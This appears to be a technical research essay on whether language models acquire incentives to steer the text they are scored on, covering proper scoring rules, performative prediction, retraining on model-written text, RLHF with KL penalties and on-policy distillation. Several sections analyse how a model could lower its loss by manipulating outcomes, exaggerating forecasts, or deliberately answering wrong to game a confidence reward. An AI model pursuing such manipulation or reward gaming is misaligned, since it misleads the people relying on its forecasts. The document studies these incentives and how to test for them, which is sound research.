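*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next segment of text instead of the next token. Under an improper reward, this change can alter which first token the model should choose. If the model received a reward of 1 for matching a two-token segment exactly and 0 otherwise, its best guess in the two-token language would be Bc, even though A is the more likely first token.

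### When "non-myopic" describes the failure

The commenter on *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* doubted that "non-myopic" was an especially useful description of models without a proper loss. The earlier test also works here. It checks whether the best probability of A changes when three equally likely tokens follow B and A stays at 0.6.

| Loss | Best probability of A, token by token | Whole texts | Whole texts, changed language |
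|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Log loss with label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.589 |
| Li and colleagues' family, α = 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.692 |
| Linear score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The token-by-token values are the same in both languages. Most of the training methods above, including fine-tuning with the linear score, work token by token, and the reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training has the same optimum as the linear score. The commenter is right about these methods. They produce overconfident or underconfident forecasts, but the errors are unrelated to later tokens. "Non-myopic" doesn't describe scheduled sampling well either, since its main fault is that the model learns to ignore earlier tokens.

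The term "non-myopic" describes the linear score on whole texts, where the best first token switches from B to A when B's continuation becomes harder to predict. It also describes the focal loss on whole texts, but that loss favours the token with the less predictable continuation. In the original language, that token is A, and scoring whole texts with the focal loss raises its probability from 0.538 to 0.652. Predicting which token a non-myopic model will favour therefore requires knowing the loss.

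## Predictions that change the text they are scored on

Under a strictly proper loss, a model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the true probabilities, as long as its predictions don't affect them. If its predictions can change the text, the model may be able to lower its expected loss by making the text easier to predict, without becoming more accurate. The argument's second premise rules this out, and training on a fixed collection of text satisfies that premise.

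### The cost of steering on fixed text

Suppose a model of the two-token language raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.9 because the token after B is easy to predict. Its predictions for the second token remain correct. The table gives its expected log loss on real text and on text it generates.

| Probability of B | Source of the text | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
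| 0.4 | Real text | 0.673 | 0.659 | 1.332 |
| 0.9 | Real text | 1.424 | 0.659 | 2.083 |
| 0.9 | The model | 0.325 | 0.110 | 0.435 |

On real text, the change raises the loss on the first token by 0.751 nats and doesn't lower the loss on the second, because 60% of real texts still begin with A. If the model wrote the text, only 10% of texts would begin with A, and the loss on the second token would fall to 0.110 nats. The loss on the first token would fall too, since that token would be drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities.

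Greedy and lookahead prediction also differ on text that the model writes. Raising B from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the total loss to 1.242, as calculated earlier, although it makes the first token harder to predict. Lowering B to 0.3 reduces the loss on the first token to 0.611 but raises the total to 1.380. Starting from the true probabilities, a greedy model would therefore move towards A and a lookahead model towards B. If the model can also change its second-token predictions, it can reach a loss of zero by always writing the same text, even if that text is Ax, which has a true probability of only 0.2.

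### The rare-token test

The example of the strange token comes from a test for steering that the 2022 post proposed. In the example, the token follows "this" once in 10,000 cases and leads to a run of a's. A tester would prompt the model with "this" and check whether it produces the token. The post gives the token's probability as 0.1%, but one case in 10,000 is 0.01%.

Suppose a model raises the strange token's probability to one half and scales down the others. Its loss falls by 8.5 nats in the one case where the token occurs and rises by 0.69 nats in each of the other 9,999, a net increase of about 6,900 nats. The change doesn't lower its loss on the run of a's, which was already easy to predict after the strange token.

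When the model is scored on text it wrote, the same change could lower its total loss. If each of the next 100 tokens has a loss of 3 nats in ordinary English and almost zero in a run of a's, producing the strange token half the time would reduce the total loss by about 150 nats, on average, per use of "this".

An ideal next-token predictor would therefore pass the test. A real model could fail it without steering, because models can misjudge rare tokens for other reasons, such as having memorized an unusual passage. To check for this, a tester could add a control token that is equally rare after "this" but leads into ordinary text. Steering should raise the probability of the token that leads to the a's but not the probability of the control. The post also acknowledged that suitable tokens would be hard to find, because someone would have to search an enormous training set for them.

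### Consequence-blindness and passive environments

Some writers on AI safety call a training objective consequence-blind if it does not depend on what a prediction would cause. Next-token training on fixed text is consequence-blind. The probabilities a transformer outputs cannot affect its losses at later positions, although the intermediate results it passes between positions can.

Consequence-blindness doesn't restrict what a model can predict. A consequence-blind model can predict the moves of a chess player who thinks ten moves ahead, or the lies of a manipulative character, because its training text includes examples of both. Its training doesn't reward predictions for their effects.

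The theory of sequential decisions has an older and more general version of this result. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* describes a system that sees a sequence of symbols and, at each step, takes an action and incurs a loss. The action can be anything, including a probability forecast. In the general case, the best action is the one with the lowest total expected loss, assuming the best possible choices at every later step, so finding it may require lookahead.

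Hutter notes that the greedy strategy, which minimizes only the current expected loss, is just as good under two conditions:

- The probabilities of the symbols do not depend on the system's actions.
- The loss at each step does not depend on its earlier actions.

This is because, as in the earlier proof for strictly proper losses, each action affects only its own term in the expected total. Here, though, the loss needn't be proper. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers a system that earns one point for each correct guess, and finds that its best guess does not depend on how many steps ahead it plans.

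### Losses with memory

Hutter's second condition can fail even when the model's predictions don't change the text. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on the second token by the probability that the model gave to the first, so that the second token counts for less after a surprising first one. The model can then steer by giving A a lower probability, which reduces the loss on the hard tokens that follow A. In the two-token language, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of about 0.56.

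A loss that depends on earlier actions in this way has memory. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues studied such losses in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (2002) because some actions have long-term effects and, in some systems, switching between actions adds to the loss. They compared online methods, which must choose each action before seeing the next observation, with the best member of a set of reference strategies. They found that key properties of the problem without memory did not carry over, and concluded that the two problems are basically different.

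With a finite set of reference strategies, their upper bound on the average excess loss over n steps shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for earlier bounds on losses without memory. Ignoring constants, the bounds after a million steps are 0.01 and 0.001. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that memory must slow learning. In *Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory*, Anava, Hazan and Mannor later reported algorithms with optimal bounds for certain convex losses with memory.

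Ordinary pretraining adds up the token losses with fixed weights, so earlier predictions don't affect how later ones are scored. A more serious problem for the argument is that predictions might change the text itself.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run may help cause the run by persuading customers to withdraw their money. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that affect what they predict, in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces concern about such forecasts in AI safety to Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 work on oracle AI, meaning AI systems that only answer questions.

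Let p be the reported probability of an outcome and f(p) its true probability once the report is public. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people react to it. A report is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score after accounting for that reaction.

It might seem that a strictly proper score would make the two coincide. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that it generally doesn't. Their simplest model is a straight line,

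f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

where p* is the fixed point and α measures how strongly the outcome responds to the report.

In the two-token language, suppose public forecasts influence how people begin their texts, with p* = 0.6 for A and α = 0.4. If a forecaster raises her report by 0.1, the true probability of A rises by 0.04.

| Reported probability of A | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
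|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.60 | 0.480 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.468 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.464 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.480 |

The best report is 0.8, although the true probability is then only 0.68. Exaggerating makes A more likely and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Up to 0.8, this gain outweighs the penalty for misreporting the probability. Even a report of 1 scores as well as the honest report. With the log loss, the best report is about 0.73, and the true probability is then about 0.65.

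This is steering under a strictly proper loss. It can happen with a single token, because the forecaster lowers its expected loss by making that token more predictable.

### How large the error can be

The example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper score and any report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, there is a response function for which that report is the only fixed point but a different report has a higher expected score. They also prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that an optimal report which gives every outcome a nonzero probability is also a fixed point.

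The exceptions require a coincidence. In the straight-line model with the Brier loss, the best report satisfies

p − f(p) = α(p − 1/2),

unless this would put it outside the range from 0 to 1. The error disappears if the report has no influence or if the best report is exactly one half, where a small change in the true probability doesn't affect the expected loss. In the example, the error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

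Oesterheld and colleagues also give a general bound on the error. The bound is the strength of the report's influence, times how steeply an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the probabilities change, divided by how sharply that score curves. When the curvature is strong, a false report loses more expected score. For the Brier loss with two outcomes, the error in each probability is at most half of α, which is 0.2 in the example and would be 0.005 if α were 0.01.

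The bound on the distance between the best report and the fixed point is looser. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when α can be close to 1, the best report can be almost accurate and still be far from the only fixed point. In their example, the fixed point is 0.8, but the true probability stays so close to the report that a report near zero is almost accurate. That report can score better than the fixed point because the outcome is more predictable when its probability is near zero.

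Some response functions have several fixed points, which are reports that are accurate once people have reacted to them. In the bank-run example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected Brier loss is 0.48 at 0.6 and 0.18 at 0.1 or 0.9, so even a forecaster who considers only accurate reports has a reason to prefer some outcomes to others.

For two outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as desired by choosing an unusual strictly proper score, but the penalty for a false report then varies enormously between probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so if a model's predictions affected its text and its training took that effect into account, a better scoring rule could not guarantee honest predictions.

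The errors were sizeable in simulations with five outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions and completed the calculation for 948. The average vector distance between the optimal report and the resulting true probabilities was 0.100. These functions are artificial, and many give a single forecast far more influence than a language model's prediction is likely to have on later text.

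### Why retraining need not lead to steering

The forecaster who reports 0.8 takes into account how her report will change the outcome. Ordinary training collects data, treats them as fixed and adjusts the model to fit them, so it doesn't take such effects into account.

Oesterheld and colleagues split the gradient of the expected score into two parts. The gradient shows how the score changes when the report changes slightly. One part pulls the report towards the current true probability, and the other measures how a change in the outcome would affect the score. At the honest report of 0.6 in the example, the first part is zero, but the second would reduce the Brier loss by 0.16 per unit increase in the report. Training that treats its data as fixed leaves out the second part.

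Suppose a developer publishes a forecast of 0.9 for A, collects the resulting texts and trains a new model on them. The new model's forecast is 0.72, and repeating the procedure gives 0.648 and then 0.619. The forecasts approach the fixed point of 0.6 rather than 0.8, the report with the higher expected score.

Retraining doesn't always converge. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, gives a standard condition for convergence to a unique stable model. The data must respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature and smoothness of the loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that under strong influence, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, so it extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models. A model whose retraining never converges may keep making inaccurate predictions,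 but that alone doesn't mean it is steering.

### Model-written text in the training data

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. Within a single training run, this doesn't violate the argument's second premise, because the text already exists and the new model can't change it. But it does change the frequencies that an ideal model would learn. If earlier models wrote too many texts beginning with B, an ideal new model will predict B at its frequency in the combined text.

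The feedback appears over several generations. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a language model that repeatedly learns from a mixture of fresh real text and text written by its latest version. Let P* be the real next-token distribution, Pₜ the model's distribution after t rounds and λ the share of model-written text. An ideal model trained with the log loss matches the mixture exactly, so

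Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

The model's difference from P* is multiplied by λ each round. Suppose the true probability of B in the two-token language is 0.4, but the first model gives it 0.9. If each new training set is 90% text from the latest model and 10% real text (λ = 0.9), the model's probability of B is 0.85 after one round, 0.574 after ten and 0.403 after fifty. It approaches the true probability even with only 10% real text.

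If all of the text comes from the model, λ is 1 and the ideal model does not change. In the earlier calculation, a model scored on its own text could lower its loss to zero because the optimization included the effect of its predictions on the text. Hardt's procedure fits each new model only to the text it receives, and this fitting does not favor models that would make the next batch more predictable.

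Hardt also considers developers who keep all earlier text and add fixed amounts of real and model-written text each round. The model still approaches the real distribution, but slowly. If 10% of each addition is real, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

These results assume unlimited data and an ideal model. With finite samples, training on model-written text can eliminate rare tokens. If a model writes "this" 10,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time that the strange token comes next, there is a 37% chance that the token never appears. A model that matches this sample exactly gives the token zero probability, and no later model trained only on its text can recover it. This loss is a form of model collapse, which can make text more predictable even when models have no incentive to steer it.

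Human selection can have a similar effect. Suppose people are twice as likely to publish a model's text if it begins with B, and each new model learns only from the published texts. The odds of B double every round, so the probability of B rises from 0.4 to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. Each model accurately predicts its training text, and people's preferences cause the drift.

### Online updating

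Some systems update continuously while in use, which shortens the time between a prediction and its effect on the training data. Whether this creates an incentive to steer depends on what the updates optimize. Updates that treat the latest data as fixed leave out the steering part of the gradient, as ordinary retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient updates of this kind also lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

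Regret, a common performance measure in online learning, compares a learner's total loss with what it could have achieved by acting differently. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternative forecasts on the outcomes that actually occurred, and show that low regret then requires accurate predictions. They contrast this with a setting studied by Jagadeesan and colleagues in 2022, in which learners with low regret converge to performatively optimal predictions. If a developer instead scores a different forecast on what would have happened had the system published it, the score includes the forecast's effect on the outcome and so may reward steering.

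*Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (2022) gives a framework in which the current loss can depend on the whole history of decisions. The framework covers an online version of performative prediction, where predictions influence the data they are scored on.

The usual updates in scheduled sampling also treat the model's own tokens as fixed, but reinforcement learning on whole responses can reward a token for what follows it.

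### Incentives and behaviour

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines terms for these cases. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the distribution of its own data. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour at better than chance levels, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

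A model has no incentive to steer the text it is trained on when that text is fixed. If the model influences its future training text, it may have this incentive, but ordinary next-token training can keep it hidden because each update does not account for the model's effect on later data.

Developers could select for steering by accident when they choose between models. Suppose they deploy one model that gives B a probability of 0.4 and another that gives it 0.9, then train a successor to each on a mixture of half real text and half text from the deployed model. An ideal successor to the first model has a loss of 1.332 on its own mixture. The second model's mixture begins with B 65% of the time, and an ideal successor has a loss of 1.032 on it. If the developers keep the line of models with the lower loss, they favor the one that steers, even though every training run used a proper loss on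 fixed text. Scoring both successors on the same independent sample of real text would remove this advantage.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* proposes unit tests for whether a system pursues an incentive. The tests are environments so simple that a system should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In a more complex environment, a system might fail to do so because it lacks capacity or training.

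The two-token language could serve as such a test. Researchers could start with an accurate model and repeatedly retrain it on a mix of its own output and real text. Without steering, the probability of B should stay near 0.4, apart from random error. If it rises, the cause could be steering or something else, such as a selection rule that favours B. To distinguish these, researchers could repeat the experiment in the changed language used earlier, where three equally likely tokens follow B.

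Hardt's results are theorems about ideal retraining. They show what such an experiment should find if the model doesn't steer, but they aren't evidence of how trained language models behave. A model might also learn to steer even though its training didn't reward steering, especially in rare or impossible contexts, where the loss has little influence.

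## Training on rewards for whole responses

Reinforcement learning on whole responses takes into account a prediction's effect on later text, which ordinary retraining leaves out. The model writes a complete response to a prompt, and a grader, which can be a person, another model or a program that checks the answer, gives the response a score called the reward. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. Because the score covers the whole response, the way training changes an early token's probability depends on the text that came after it.

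Developers usually train language models on rewards for whole responses after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. The language model writes its own contexts during this training, so the argument's second premise fails. The first premise also fails, because a reward for pleasing a reader is not a proper score for a forecast.

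### Expected reward minus KL divergence

A common objective for this stage is

J(p) = E[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here p is the model being trained, r(y) is the reward for a whole text y, and the average is over texts the model writes. The reference model p₀ is usually a copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving p away from p₀.

If the model can represent any distribution, the best one is

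p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts. To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β(ln p\*(y) − ln p₀(y) + ln Z), and put the result into J. The terms with p₀ cancel and leave

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*).

Only the divergence depends on p, and it is zero only when p = p\*. The result is old, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for models that act as agents.

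Suppose the reference model gives every text in the two-token language its true probability, β is 1, and the reward is ln 3 (about 1.099) for texts that end in c and 0 for all others. The exponentiated reward is then 3 for Bc and 1 for the other texts.

| Text | Reference probability | Times exponentiated reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| Ay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
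| Az | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| Bc | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.667 |

The probability of B rises from 0.4 to 0.667, although B itself earns nothing. The model gives up some closeness to the reference on the first token for a reward on the second, which is steering. It stops at 0.667 because further movement costs more than it earns:

| Probability of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
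| 0.4 | 0.439 | 0 | 0.439 |
| 0.667 | 0.732 | 0.145 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 1.099 | 0.916 | 0.182 |

Now suppose training credits each token only with the reward and divergence at its own position. The reward arrives with c, so the first token gets none of it and the probability of B stays at 0.4. The second token's probabilities don't change either, because c already has probability 1 after B and never follows A. Greedy and lookahead training therefore give different models here, even when both reach their optimum. The full-credit answer agrees with the soft-value recursion described earlier, which passes the reward for c back to B.

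The size of the shift depends on β. The best probability of B is 0.536 with β = 2 and 0.857 with β = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

### Reward as evidence

At β = 0, a model that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several texts if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it. The paper lists reports of such training producing less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

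They argue that training with the KL term amounts to Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood of some evidence, and p\* is the posterior. In the example, it is as if someone picked a text from the language and reported an observation that is three times as likely for texts ending in c. A forecaster who knew the language and heard the report would give B a probability of 0.667.

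So the trained model still has a definite joint distribution, and its next-token probabilities are correct for that distribution. If a developer collected a large corpus in which Bc made up two thirds, an ideal next-token predictor trained on it with the log loss would be identical to the reward-trained model. Under this objective, an ideal model deviates from a forecast in exactly one way, which the reward and β determine, whereas the commenter remarked that a model without a proper loss can deviate in many ways.

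Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence, and that methods which minimise a slightly different divergence get comparable results, though they don't count as reinforcement learning. They admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and gives little guidance on settings such as β.

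Blondel and colleagues describe the same training as distilling an energy-based model into a next-token model. The formula for p\* scores whole texts, but there are too many possible texts to sample from it directly, so developers train a next-token model to approximate it.

It is less certain how closely real training follows the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which accepts the Bayesian reading, notes that using an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. There is no particular reason to expect a model stopped early to match p\*.

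### The InstructGPT experiment

The steering experiment in the 2022 LessWrong post used InstructGPT, OpenAI's versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It used over 1,000 prompts, each with two options labelled by neutral tokens such as "A" and "B". One option was harmless and the other contained profanity or a false claim. Each prompt asked the model to choose between them with equal probability, and the experiment measured the probability the model gave each label as the next token.

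Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably favoured the label of the harmless option. The base GPT-3 models didn't, and when both options were alike, the InstructGPT models split their probability almost evenly. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of independent prompts would provide, because the authors made the prompts by combining about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates. They advised readers to widen the error bars.

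They first took the result as a sign of non-myopia, reasoning that a model would avoid a neutral letter only because of the text that would come after it. They later withdrew this interpretation because the offensive option was already in the prompt, next to its label. A model could therefore learn to avoid a letter beside offensive words without anticipating what comes after it.

OpenAI trained most of these models by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that graders had rated 7 out of 7, although many people assumed it had used RLHF. The method for the smallest model was unclear. Supervised fine-tuning is next-token training on fixed text, and it can produce the same shift as a reward. Suppose graders in the two-token language give top marks three times as often to texts that end in c as to other texts. Two thirds of the texts with top marks then begin with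 B, so an ideal next-token predictor trained on them gives B a probability of 0.667, without accepting a higher loss on one token to reduce the loss on another.

The authors planned a follow-up with two kinds of prompts. After one kind, a letter alone would be a complete answer. After the other, the model would be expected to repeat the whole option, including any offensive words. The authors would count it as evidence of non-myopia if models avoided the offensive option's letter much more strongly after the second kind.

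That comparison would rule out a simple tendency to avoid letters near offensive words, but not the effect of filtered text. Graders would mark down a response that repeats the offensive option but might accept a bare letter. The filtered text would then contain fewer of the letters that lead to repetition, so an accurate next-token predictor would show the pattern the experiment was designed to detect.

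The commenter who had imagined a prompt about an inoffensive AI raised a similar objection with two more cases. In one, developers train a model without the prompt to imitate a model that has it. In the other, they use reinforcement learning to penalise any conversation in which the model says something offensive. A competent model should avoid tokens that lead to offensive text in all three cases, so the commenter thought people should call it myopic in all of them or in none.

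One of the post's authors replied that the cases differ in whether the prompt asks for inoffensive text and whether training used whole completions. The commenter seems right about what a tester can see, since each model gives correct next-token probabilities for some distribution of inoffensive text. But the author has a point about the training, because only the reinforcement learning credits a token with a penalty that arrives later. "Non-myopic" therefore makes more sense as a description of how training assigns credit than as a property someone could infer from a model's choice of letters.

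### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation isolates the question of credit, because the model generates its own text but gets a separate score for every token. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text generated by a stronger teacher model. In the on-policy version, the student generates the text, and the reward for each token is ln q − ln p, where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. Averaged over the texts the student generates, the total reward per text is −KL(p ‖ q). Researchers call this the negative reverse KL because the KL in pretraining has the real distribution first and the model's second.

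A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count toward a token's credit. The credit is the token's own reward, plus γ times the next token's reward, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. It is just the token's own reward when γ = 0, and the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the text when γ = 1.

If the student can match the teacher in every context, the discount doesn't change the optimum. Copying the teacher brings the divergence to zero at every position, so the student gains nothing by choosing its contexts. For text that a model writes itself, this is the closest counterpart to the claim that greedy and lookahead prediction coincide.

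The discount matters when the student can't match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the teacher matches the two-token language exactly, but the student can only write x after A. With γ = 0, the student still copies the teacher's first-token probabilities and gives B a probability of 0.4. With γ = 1, it gives B a probability of 0.667, because it can write only Ax and Bc, and the teacher gives Bc twice the probability of Ax. This shift towards B, where the student can imitate the teacher better, lowers the divergence for whole texts from 0.659 to 0.511.

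When several teachers disagree, the best compromise for a student is the distribution that minimises its average reverse KL from all of them. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this distribution in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*. It gives each text a probability proportional to the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of that teacher's weight, so its next-token probabilities depend on a sum over all continuations. The reference model can count as one of the teachers, so even distillation from a single outside teacher can involve such a compromise.

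Suppose two teachers have equal weight in the two-token language. One gives the true probabilities, and the other treats all pairs of tokens as equally likely. The compromise between them is proportional to the square root of each pair's true probability. It gives A a probability of 0.680, while compromising on the first token alone gives 0.551. A's probability is higher with lookahead because A's continuations are more varied.

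Di and colleagues show that this preference can make a student less likely to choose the correct first token when the text is long. In their example, the student has two teachers. One is an expert with a weight of 0.9, which chooses the correct first token with probability 0.99 and then continues predictably. If its first token is wrong, it picks between two tokens at random from then on. The other teacher picks between two tokens at random throughout. By their formula, the student's probability of the correct first token is 0.984 for a text of one token, 0.845 for 40 tokens and below one half for 68 tokens or more. A student trained on text from both teachers would give it 0.941 at any length. These calculations are for ideal students, and Di and colleagues offer them only as a possible explanation for problems others have seen with long responses.

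### Why developers ignore later tokens

Many developers set the discount to zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) says that values above zero are more correct mathematically but didn't improve performance. With a discount of zero, the lab raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that further training on teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%.

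In one of its examples, a student gets a question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong by treating it as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is easy to predict from the reasoning before it. Scoring each token can therefore identify an early mistake without working backwards from the final answer.

The main objection to full credit is that it makes training updates noisier. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, compare upper bounds on the variance of these updates. For a response of T tokens, the bound grows with T² when each token gets only its own reward, and with T⁴ when it also gets credit for all later rewards. In a small artificial task, raising γ from 0 (own reward only) to 1 (full credit) made the updates noisier, and at γ = 1 the model drifted instead of moving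 steadily towards its target. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that summing later rewards introduces a bias related to response length.

Ignoring later tokens has a drawback too. Fu and colleagues found that students could fall into repetition loops without much penalty, because once a loop has begun, the teacher also assigns high probability to the next repetition. Full credit may not fix this, since student and teacher agree within a loop, and in the example above full credit drew the student towards text on which the two agree. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns more generally that rewards further along a student's text may be less reliable as well as noisier.

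Fu and colleagues kept the discount at zero and instead improved the score by comparing student and teacher over the teacher's most probable tokens at each position, not only the token the student wrote. On five mathematics tests, the student's average rose from 28.2 before training to 36.4 with the standard method and 41.7 with theirs. But the standard method reached 40.7 when it ignored special tokens that the two models write differently, so most of the gap between the methods had little to do with how ordinary text was scored.

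Training that scores each token separately can still go wrong because of the contexts it uses. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) constructs a case in which a bad student often reaches a situation that a good student would avoid, but would handle poorly if it got there. If the developer compares the students on texts already collected, the good one looks worse, and training keeps the bad one. The paper proposes giving less weight to contexts that the student being evaluated would rarely reach.

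A separate shortcut, which developers usually take, is to treat the reward as a fixed number, even though it contains the student's own probability and so changes as the student changes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *OPD+* that this does no harm for the reverse KL, because the omitted term averages to zero, but gives wrong updates for other divergences. On a test of tool use, the student scored 24.6% before training. Training with the forward KL lowered its score to 0% with the shortcut but raised it to 59.0% with the missing term restored. Training with the reverse KL raised it to 60.0% even with the shortcut. All of these runs used a discount of zero, so they don't measure the value of lookahead.

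### Calibration after reward training

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 60% likely happen 60% of the time. Reward training doesn't push a model to stay calibrated about real text. In the earlier example, the trained model gives B a probability of 0.667, but only 40% of real texts begin with B, and the model's expected log loss on real text rises from 1.332 to 1.481. More reward training wouldn't help, because the model has already reached its optimum.

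Rewards for correct answers cause overconfidence even when the answer is a single token. Suppose that, given a prompt, "yes" is right with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is the linear score again, so with no KL term the best model always answers "yes". With a KL term, an accurate reference model and β = 0.1, the best model says "yes" with probability 0.917.

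Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, measured the effect on small models. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions with reinforcement learning from a checkable reward. For programming problems, the reward was for passing all the unit tests, and for translation it was the BLEU score. They also tried their own method, energy-based fine-tuning. The log loss in the table is for held-out real text.

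| Training | Log loss, coding | Accuracy, coding | Log loss, translation | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.484 | 1.870 | 0.644 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.483 | 1.782 | 0.717 |
| Checkable reward | 0.774 | 0.535 | 2.454 | 0.697 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.548 | 1.670 | 0.725 |

The checkable reward made the coding model more accurate but more than doubled its log loss. Log loss rose less when training started from a model that had already had some ordinary fine-tuning, but at 0.389 it was still worse than with no training at all. On translation, some outputs began well and then turned into lists of versions in other languages.

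These figures show that the models became worse forecasters of human-written solutions. They don't directly measure how often the models are right when they express a given confidence in an answer. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters for coding and 1 billion for translation, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

### Making the reward proper again

In 2025, researchers proposed rewards that score a model's stated confidence as well as its answer. The model gives an answer and a number c, its probability that the answer is right. The reward is 1 minus a Brier penalty of (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and 0 minus a Brier penalty of c² if it is wrong.

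If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence c equals p, which makes the expected reward p − p(1 − p) = p². In the yes-or-no example, answering "yes" earns 0.36 on average with a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 with a confidence of 1. Answering "no" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. Since p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

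The log loss is also strictly proper, but it would not work as well in this role, because the model could get a higher reward on hard questions by answering wrong on purpose. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right and the model reports 20% confidence. Its average reward would be 0.2 for correctness minus a log loss of 0.5, or −0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get 0.

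The Brier penalty is a proper scoring rule only for the probability that the model states. The reward still favors answering "yes" every time, so the probabilities of the answer tokens remain poor estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct.

Energy-based fine-tuning instead trains the model to match the whole distribution of continuations. For each context taken from real text, the model writes several short continuations. A frozen copy of the original model converts each one and the real continuation into a list of numbers called features. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and the average features of real continuations. To lower this loss, training rewards a continuation for resembling the real one and penalises it for resembling the model's other continuations.

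The loss is strictly proper if the features are rich enough that two distributions with the same feature averages must be identical. With a separate feature for every possible text, it equals the Brier loss on whole texts, apart from a constant. If the features are not rich enough, the loss is proper but not strictly proper. For example, if the only feature in the two-token language recorded whether a text ends in c, a model that wrote Ax with probability 0.6 and Bc with probability 0.4 would have a loss of zero despite having the wrong distribution.

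Jelassi and colleagues take features from three depths of the network and hypothesise that these are close to rich enough. In their experiments they also rescale the features, which changes the objective somewhat, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly.

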